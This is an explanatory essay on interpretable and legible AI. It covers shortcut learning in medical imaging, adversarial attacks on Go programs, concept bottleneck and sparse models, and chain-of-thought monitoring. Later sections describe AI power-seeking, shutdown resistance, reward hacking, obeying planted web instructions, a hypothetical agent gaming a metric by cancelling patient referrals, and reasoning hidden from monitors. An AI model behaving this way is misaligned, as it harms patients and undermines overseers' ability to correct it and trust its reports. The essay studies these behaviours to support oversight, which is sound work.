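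A requirement for recognizable reasons would rule out relying on the side markers, since no doctor would accept a style of lettering as a sign of disease. It might still allow a system to rely on which hospital a scan came from. A doctor who knows that a third of the scans at Mount Sinai show pneumonia has a recognizable and correct reason to suspect it in the next scan there, but that reason is of no use in Indiana.

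### Age, sex and race

Familiar facts about patients can also act as shortcuts. Models can read a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether this affects diagnosis. They trained 3,456 models on one large collection of chest X-rays and measured how much the rate of harmful errors, mainly missed disease, differed between groups of patients. In ordinary models, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

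The gaps tended to be larger in models whose internal features contained more demographic information, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the cases reported. These correlations don't prove that the models used a shortcut, because a model can contain such information without using it. But training methods that discouraged reliance on group membership closed the gaps on familiar data with little loss of accuracy.

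That fairness often did not carry over to new data. Yang and colleagues compared fairness on familiar and unfamiliar data for 16 combinations of disease and patient group. In five of them, models that were fairer on familiar data tended to be less fair on unfamiliar data, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Choosing the model that contained the least demographic information led to fairer results on unfamiliar data than choosing the one that was fairest on familiar data. This supports the argument about stable causes, since the link between race and disease can arise through income or access to care, which vary from place to place.

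Radiologists may hold up better in new conditions because they cannot read race from an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared them with a general-purpose X-ray model in 2025. The model picked up much more demographic information than the radiologists did, and its diagnostic performance differed more between demographic groups.

But age and sex are sometimes real causes. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where removing information about a patient's sex would be a mistake. Whether a model should use a patient's sex depends on the disease, so it isn't enough that everyone recognizes the feature.

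### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. According to Caruana (2017), doctors would have used the predictions to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), applied a readable kind of model to this problem. A *generalized additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

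log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Log-odds are probabilities rescaled so that contributions can be added, and b is a starting value. The features here are examples, and the researchers' version also had terms for pairs of features. A doctor can see from each curve how the model uses that feature. The asthma curve showed that a history of the condition *lowered* the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, the opposite of what doctors would expect.

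The rule was true of the 14,199 patients in the records. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) explains that the asthmatic patients died less often than the others because they had all received aggressive care. A program using the rule would have moved asthmatic patients down the queue for a hospital bed.

A hypothetical example shows why that is dangerous. Suppose that 11 in 100 ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that 8 in 100 asthmatic patients die when doctors treat them intensively, but 20 in 100 would die if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly ranks the asthmatic patients as safer under the care they received. But the hospital needs to know their risk without that care, which the records don't show. If the hospital sends them home because of the model's ranking, it creates a distribution shift, and their death rate rises to 20 in 100.

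More testing might not have revealed the danger. The rule would have predicted well on further records from the same hospital, and from any other hospital whose doctors gave asthmatic patients extra care. Doctors noticed the danger because they could read the model and knew something about asthma that the records did not contain.

There are at least two ways to repair such a model. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers flattened the asthma curve so that asthma had no effect on the score. They called this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The other way is to add the missing cause, the care that patients received, as a feature and retrain the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that asthma would then probably raise the predicted risk.

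Asthma was a recognizable feature, so a rule that limited models to features doctors already use would have allowed it, even though the case is often taken as an argument for recognizable features. Patients were protected because a doctor could see the direction of the effect and object to it. Caruana draws this lesson in the 2017 slides, where he insists that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is used.

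Experts can only judge a model's rules against what they already know. They would not have noticed a wrong rule that agreed with medical opinion, and a real discovery might at first have looked as wrong to them as the asthma rule. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a more doubtful edit to a pneumonia model, whose predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89 percent between ages 86 and 87. The researchers smoothed out the jump because it looked implausible, but noted that only further causal experiments could establish the true effect of age.

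### The ring that Go programs do not see

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. Programs have been much stronger than the best people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting well above human strength, though it plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before it loses the ring. People find the danger easy to see. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned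 the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test. But the attacker began winning again, using a slightly different ring, after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program.

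In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one defence, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers that used rings. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable.

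| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The nine-round defender beat almost every attacker it had trained against, and new attacks were less reliable when it searched further ahead. But at 512 search steps, a new attacker trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defender beat it in 81 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues' other defence replaced KataGo's image-style network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is training a program only against itself.

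The rings that fooled each version of KataGo look much alike to a person, and a novice who learns to defend against one can defend against the others. KataGo seems to have learned each ring more or less separately. This is good evidence that a system can far outperform people on average and still lack a simple concept that would have protected it.

The attack on KataGo is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. They found it by training a program against a fixed copy of KataGo that they could query at will. Nobody can run a similar search on a human player, so nobody knows how many blind spots it would find.

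### Moving a model's concepts towards ours

In these examples, people compared systems that differed in many ways or found a fault in a single system. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled experiment in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They made existing vision models' concepts more like human ones and measured what changed.

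The researchers started with 4.7 million answers from people asked which of three pictures was the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", until it predicted these answers well. They then used the teacher to predict how people would answer for about ten million new sets of three photographs, and how uncertain they would be, and trained other models to match those predictions.

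The original models were good at some fine distinctions but poor at broad ones. One placed lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures shared colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed them near other animals. On puzzles about broad categories, its agreement with people rose from 36.1 percent, little better than guessing, to 65.7 percent. Two people agree about 62 percent of the time.

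The changed models also handled new material better. When researchers gave them a single labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also improved when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. Every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people get right.

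This is the most direct support for the idea that human-like concepts help a system in new conditions. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not restrict the models to recognizable features. The models could still use faint textures, and nobody could read their reasons. The tests also favour human concepts, because people chose the categories. Grouping animals as people do helps a model sort pictures of animals, but it may not help a model predict which patients will develop cancer. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgements vary between cultures and contain errors, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

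Some human-like concepts may also arise without any such training. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of internal measurements across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The measurements that recurred across many networks also best matched human brain activity. Buckner's triangulation test gives more weight to a pattern when different methods find it, so it would often favour features that people share. Chen and Bonner did not test whether those features hold up under a distribution shift.

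### Familiar cues and familiar scores

A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields can learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. It fails there even though people can recognize grass as easily as a cow and see why grass suggests one. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes research in which models gave different labels to the same object in different surroundings. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note similar problems in psychology and education, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. For example, a pupil takes a shortcut by learning to spot the kind of question that comes up in the exam.

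When a model relies on a shortcut that people recognize rather than an unfamiliar one, a person inspecting the model has a chance to object, because people can often reject a bad cue once they notice it. Being recognizable does not make the cue itself more reliable.

Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy carries over better than fairness. In every combination of disease and patient group they examined, models that were more accurate on X-rays like those they were trained on also tended to be more accurate on X-rays from elsewhere. A hospital choosing between two programs might therefore do well to pick the one with the better test score, regardless of what that program relies on.

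The result is limited evidence against the requirement. The models were all neural networks of the same design, trained in different ways, so the comparison did not include a readable model. The correlation also reflects only how the models rank against each other, so all of them could get worse in the new hospital and still keep the same order.

### Alien motives

A similar dispute concerns the goals of AI systems. When a colleague is honest because she values honesty, others have some idea how she will behave in a new situation. An AI agent might behave just as well in every test for reasons that no person would have.

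Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines this worry as it appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, present training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour. The world such an AI would most want would be almost worthless to people. A superintelligent AI would be able to take power and create that world, so building one would end in disaster.

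Carlsmith agrees that if an AI pursues a long-term goal as hard as possible, even a small error in the goal could ruin the result. But Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something less demanding, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown or seize power). Such an AI needs to recognize and reject forbidden actions, which it can do without wanting the same future as people do.

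To show how much error this allows, Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gives the same answers throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets, or their disagreements there do not lead it to seek power. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice.

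Carlsmith thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like classifying photographs of cats, while optimizing the whole future is more like producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that people would not make, yet they can classify new photographs well enough to be useful. Producing the most cat-like image is a harder test, because the search for an extreme will find any place where the model's concept of a cat differs from ours.

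Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposing view that powerful AI will be pushed to extremes anyway. They argue that today's systems only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent one would encounter them constantly because it would have so many more options. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection gave people desires that led to children, and the difference between satisfying those desires and having children had little effect until contraception let people do the first without the second.

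Carlsmith thinks the shift could be smaller than that. Developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do harm, and then test it thoroughly at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that the AI couldn't tell watched tasks from unwatched ones. Carlsmith adds that current language models learn human concepts such as honesty from human text, and that their misbehavior so far has mostly been in pursuit of goals people can recognize.

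KataGo played ordinary games superbly but failed when an opponent searched for positions it misjudged. This matters for the comparison with cats because an AI that wants to achieve something and must obey a rule may itself search for gaps in the rule. Carlsmith discusses this danger as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For instance, an AI that will not lie may find another harmful option that does not count as lying. He points out that the problem would remain even if the AI had a perfectly human concept of lying. A recognizable motive would therefore make the AI easier to predict, but its rules could still have gaps.

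The asthma rule suggests a second difficulty. Asthmatic patients did well only while they received extra care, and an AI may likewise behave well in tests partly because it has nothing to gain there by misbehaving. Carlsmith treats the step from safe to dangerous situations as a serious problem for this sort of reason, and agrees that alien motives make outcomes harder to predict. He argues that alien motives alone do not imply disaster, but writes of relying on such systems that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it."

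### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Developers who want an AI to have recognizable motives can try to teach it why a rule exists. If they train it only on cases and the right answer to each, honesty and schmonesty fit those answers equally well. More cases of the same kind can't settle which concept the model adopts, but an explanation might. If a developer explains that people need to be able to rely on what the AI tells them, that reason also counts against misleading someone with a carefully chosen truth, even if no training case involved one.

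The explanation helps only if it affects what the model does. A model could learn to explain honesty very well while something else determined its behaviour, just as Claude's account of its own arithmetic doesn't match how it computes the answer. It might also interpret the explanation using concepts unlike ours.

In a fair test, researchers would give two groups of models the same cases and verdicts, but give only one group the reasons. They would then compare how the groups behave in new cases where honesty and schmonesty lead to different actions. Asking the models to explain the rule would not be enough, since both groups might do that well. Carlsmith calls for a great deal of research of this general kind, in which researchers train an AI on one range of choices and observe what it does with another.

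## What does it cost to restrict a model to recognizable features?

The hospital could stop its program from using the texture, but the program would probably miss more tumours. A *legibility cost* is the performance lost or extra computing power used to keep a system's reasons recognizable or readable. Its size depends on how engineers enforce the restriction. They can train the program to ignore patterns that a tiny change to the image would reverse, make every decision pass through concepts with medical names, or keep the model simple enough for a person to read.

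### Training against tiny changes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the usual way to discourage brittle patterns, called *adversarial training*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that keep the error small after an opponent has tampered with every image:

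min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for the altered image x + δ gets further from the correct label y. The opponent picks the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts θ to lower it. No computer can try every change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they moved the pixels seven times in whichever direction raised the loss, never shifting a pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 255. These seven extra steps make training take roughly eight times as much computation. A pattern that the opponent can reverse no longer lowers the loss, so the model comes to rely on it less.

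At first, adversarial training lowered accuracy considerably. A network that scored 95.2 percent on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training scored 87.3 percent after adversarial training, and only 45.8 percent when it was then attacked. Some small networks that could learn the task from unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. Larger networks did better, so one drawback of the method was that it needed bigger models.

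*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives the first CIFAR-10 result and the most resistant model in that comparison for each of two datasets. It also gives a later result from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which trained one model against attacks of several strengths.

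| Images | Year | Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | 8 of 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | 8 of 255 | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | 4 of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The 2026 model resists attack about as well as the 2017 one did, and an ordinary network with the same design scores about 96 percent. The loss of ordinary accuracy for similar protection has therefore fallen from about 8 points to about 2. The comparison is rough because attack methods have changed since 2017.

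The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet and remains so. Attack-resistant models published in 2019 averaged 62.6 percent accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model of that year. By 2024 the average had risen to 77.4 percent and the gap had narrowed to 14 points. Some of the gap exists because the attack-resistant models use older designs. When Bunzel compared them with ordinary ImageNet models of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points. The same comparison gave a loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but ten times as many classes. Resistance seems to reduce accuracy more when a model has to make finer distinctions.

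A hybrid that combines a resistant classifier with an ordinary one had the smallest loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary model. A hospital that wanted to exclude brittle patterns could not use the hybrid, because its ordinary classifier still relies on them.

Adversarial training can also improve a model's performance on other tasks. Engineers often train a model on ImageNet and then adapt it to a new problem with fewer labelled pictures. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that attack-resistant models, though less accurate on ImageNet, often did better than ordinary models after this adaptation. Lower accuracy on the original task can therefore overstate how much the restriction reduces a model's usefulness.

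But resistance to small changes is only a rough proxy for recognizability. If the hospital's texture withstands small changes, adversarial training will not stop the model from relying on it.

### Passing every decision through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* bases its predictions only on concepts that people have chosen. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the work between two networks. The first scores an image for each concept, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The second uses only those scores to predict the severity of arthritis. To train the networks, people must label every training image with its concepts as well as the severity.

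A doctor can correct such a model while using it. If the concept reader mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, the radiologist can change that score, and the grader recalculates the result. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary model. A correction changes the model's estimate of what is present, but it doesn't show what causes the disease. Swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling score could still improve the prediction.

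Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The knee figures are the typical error on a four-level severity scale.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
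| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading the knee X-rays. Radiologists assign the severity grade by looking at these same concepts, so it is not very surprising that the list left out little that the model needed. A list of recognizable signs might leave out more when the task is to predict cancer, because whether a patient has cancer does not depend on what a radiologist can see.

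On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points. The second row of the table suggests that the concept labels themselves helped, since a network that learned them without having to rely on them made the fewest errors. The loss came from requiring the model to base its decision only on the concepts.

Yet the list of bird concepts may have been nearly complete. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a model that read all 112 concepts correctly could identify any species with a unique set of labels. For those species, the extra errors came from misreading the concepts rather than from gaps in the list.

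### Information that leaks through

A bottleneck's accuracy can be misleading because the concept reader usually passes on *soft* scores, such as a 0.83 probability of a bone spur, rather than yes or no. The grader can learn that 0.83 tends to go with one diagnosis and 0.79 with another, though both mean "probably a bone spur". The scores then carry information beyond the concepts on the list, which researchers call *leakage*.

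*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer y that remains once the true yes-or-no concepts c are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the soft scores ĉ are known as well. If the scores added no information about y beyond what the concepts provide, the difference would be zero.

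*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concepts were unrelated to the task and the concept reader had been trained before anyone chose the task. Adding more random concepts increased the leakage. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no" for a concept, and the distances from enough boundaries, even meaningless ones, describe the image in some detail.

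In the bird test, the bottleneck model did better when its two parts were trained together, which let it adjust its version of the concepts to suit the task. Some of that improvement may therefore be leakage, and if so, a strict bottleneck would lose more than 2.4 points.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. When a doctor replaces a score of 0.83 with "yes", she deletes any other information the score contained. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts could increase a model's errors. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found the same on a set of skin images, where the list of concepts was also limited.

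Engineers can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that do this become accurate after a person has corrected many concepts, but they start out much less accurate than other models. Models trained with a penalty on surplus information did better in that comparison, starting with higher accuracy and improving steadily with each group of corrections.

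People seem able to target their corrections at the model's errors. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the odds that a participant changed a concept were about five times as high when the model had predicted the concepts incorrectly as when it had predicted them correctly.

Even a bottleneck without leakage restricts only the grader. The concept reader is an ordinary neural network and can use any pattern in the image. If the hospital's program had to base its grade on whether a margin was irregular, it could still use the invisible texture to decide that.

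### A language model built on the same plan

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for general text, so the team at the company Guide Labs produced one automatically from millions of documents. It has more than 33,000 entries, ranging from broad topics to matters of tone. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

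h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model's final step adds up the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and a remainder that holds whatever neither group captures, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributed to a word. But the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and it learns the unnamed ones without human labels. After the last stage of training, the named and unnamed concepts together supplied about 89 percent of the total contribution to the output, but that figure doesn't separate the two groups.

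In a smaller test model, the team removed the remainder. Accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage fell from about 36 to 31 percent, where guessing gives 25, and the team kept the remainder. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this kind of bypass as leakage. Steerling-8B therefore shows how much performance is lost when part of what a model uses is labelled, and restricting a model to labelled concepts would lose more.

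Madsen and colleagues report that the loss in prediction accuracy from the bottleneck does not grow with scale. They trained models with and without the bottleneck across a thousandfold range of computing power, and prediction error fell at least as fast in the models that had it. They warn that the smallest models exaggerate this trend, because the concept machinery took up 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, leaving few for anything else. In Steerling-8B it takes up 4 percent.

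The evidence is weaker at full size because the team did not train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without the bottleneck. Instead, they compared Steerling-8B with models from other developers that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests, ahead of two older models at 48.2 and 49.3 percent and behind four others at 60.0 to 67.3 percent. Differences in data and computing could explain much of the gaps in either direction.

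### Models simple enough to read whole

Rudin wants developers to avoid opaque models in serious decisions. She considers the trade-off between accuracy and readability largely a myth for *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns have a recognizable meaning, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests. She argues that a short list of rules or a weighted sum often does about as well as a neural network on such data once someone has prepared the columns carefully.

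Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, with a three-line rule list. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, but neither is very accurate, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect how little anyone can predict from such records.

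Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are many good models, at least one is probably simple. A search for a simple model should therefore often succeed, though success isn't guaranteed for any particular problem. Readability can even improve accuracy over time, because people who can read a model notice mistakes in its data, as doctors did with the asthma rule.

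Both sides of the dispute assume that simple models are easier to understand. In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with data from two areas of public policy, by measuring whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important feature. People sometimes understood the opaque models as well as the supposedly readable ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them. This finding doesn't contradict Rudin's claim about accuracy, but it weakens the case for giving up anything to get a simple model before checking that its users can understand it.

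Her claim about structured data also does not carry over directly to the hospital's scans. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so somebody must first turn the pixels into columns such as "size of nodule". If nobody has a name for the texture, it gets no column, and a simple model fitted to the table cannot use it.

### Language models with most connections removed

A person cannot understand an entire language model, but researchers at OpenAI tried to make parts of one understandable. In an ordinary model, nearly every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the connection strengths, or *weights*, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

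They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left everything else running, performance on its task collapsed, which showed that the model depended on it.

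The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which kind of mark opened it, and a later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model get the nesting depth wrong. Their test confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

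These explanations are much more complete than those a concept bottleneck provides, because they follow a computation from start to finish. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, in both training and use. The team also picked three circuits that seemed simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's work.

Making a model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think training methods could improve, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They do not expect to build a leading model this way. Instead, they suggest building a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3 from 2020,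 to learn what to look for in stronger systems.

In finer-grained follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It tested small models, including a sparse coding model of the kind Gao and colleagues built, so it does not show that the method works on larger ones.

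### Lost knowledge and immature methods

A restricted model can do worse because the permitted features leave out something true about the world, or because engineers have not yet learned to make good use of them. The two causes combine in any measured cost:

measured cost = knowledge lost + shortfall of the restricted model − shortfall of the ordinary model

The knowledge lost is the difference in performance between the best possible predictor using the whole input and the best possible one using only the permitted features. It is never negative, and better engineering cannot reduce it. Each shortfall is the gap between an actual model and the best possible one of its kind. The measured cost can fall below zero when the restricted model has the smaller shortfall. This probably explains the knee X-ray result, since the concept labels taught the model something it would otherwise have had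 to learn without them.

Restricting a model to recognizable features should lose little knowledge about everyday photographs. People decide whether a picture shows a cat by looking at it, and changes too small to see would not alter their answers, so the visible features must be nearly sufficient. Most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore probably due to immature methods and networks that are too small. The loss in accuracy has shrunk since 2017, which fits this explanation. The hundred faint clues described by Tsipras and colleagues limit accuracy permanently only where they carry information that the visible features lack.

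A model restricted to the signs that eye doctors recognized would have done little better than guessing at telling men's retinas from women's, and more data or computing power would not have helped.

A large enough sparse language model may be able to compute whatever an ordinary one does, so the restriction doesn't necessarily destroy knowledge. But sparse models need too much extra computing for most uses, and if Gao and colleagues are right about the limits of efficiency, better methods will remove only part of it.

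The hospital could find out why restricting the model makes it less accurate. Its doctors would record every visible sign they recognize on several thousand scans with known outcomes, and engineers would train the best diagnostic model they could from those records alone. This removes the concept reader's errors, because the doctors identify the signs instead. If that model caught as many cancers on new scans as the program that uses the texture, with no more false alarms, the hospital could expect a better concept reader to close most of the gap in accuracy. If it still fell well short after engineers had tried several kinds of model, the program that uses the texture would probably be relying on something the doctors had no name for.

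## What does an overseer gain from reasoning that can be read?

The hospital's scan program records only a score, but when a language model works through a problem in writing, an overseer can read what it wrote for signs that it is doing something it shouldn't.

Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent access to its booking system and asks it to shorten the average wait for a scan. By the next day the agent has cancelled 40 old referrals and the average has dropped. Its action log would look the same if those referrals had been duplicates. But if the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the oldest referrals were raising the average and that cancelling them was the quickest fix, the overseer knows that real patients have lost their place and can restore the referrals.

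Agents write far more than people could read, so developers usually have another language model, called a *monitor*, read the notes. When the monitor flags something, the developer's software can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists innocent mistakes, as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, among the things monitoring can detect.

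### Why a model would write down its intent

*Reasoning models*, which write long notes before they answer, may write down plans that their developers would object to, because developers normally score only the answer during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring results. The procedure therefore reinforces a sentence in the notes that helps the model reach a good answer, even if developers would have penalized the same sentence in the answer itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares the notes to a model's internal numbers, which training also shapes only through their results. When an ordinary chatbot is asked to think step by step, it writes the steps as part of its answer, so its training to look helpful and harmless affects them too.

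Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's notes to contain what an overseer needs. Some tasks are too hard for models to do without writing out their reasoning, and models tend to write it out even when they don't have to.

The first reason depends on the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information upwards through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers worked out about earlier words, but a result near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a word. If each layer performs one step, a model with L layers that writes n words before its answer can carry out a chain of at most

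L × (n + 1) steps

A model with 100 layers can do 100 steps in a row without writing anything, however much it has read. If it writes 50 words first, it can do up to 5,100 steps, but the calculation has to pass through a written word every 100 steps. Each word can carry only about 17 bits of information if the model chooses from 100,000 possible words. The text therefore serves as the model's working memory for any long calculation.

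Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, likely require planning this long, so a model would have to write some of the plan in its notes. People can usually understand the notes because models first learn language from human writing and keep using words with roughly their ordinary meanings.

This argument has two gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. First, it implies only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and that part could be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model. Second, nobody has established that the worst harms need difficult reasoning. An agent needs little thought to cancel 40 referrals, and simple decisions can do more damage as people trust agents with more important work.

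The second reason, that models tend to write out their reasoning, applies to some of these easier cases. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written "Let's hack" in their notes. One that obeyed an instruction planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The notes can also expose a bad goal before the model acts on it, or show that a test is faulty because the model has memorized the answers. But this tendency can weaken. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far has come from the tendency and how much from necessity.

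### What monitors catch with and without the notes

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a model's chain of thought with monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. The company built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments. In the first kind, researchers changed something in the task and checked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In the second, experts listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to work out which one the model had used. The third used facts about the result that researchers could check separately, such as whether a model had cheated on a coding task.

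OpenAI scored the monitors with a measure called G-mean²:

G-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero. One that catches 90 percent of real cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought. Longer chains were easier to monitor, and giving the monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the chain. Monitors did badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. A model may not need to plan in order to flatter someone, which would fit the necessity argument, but this result alone does not establish the cause.

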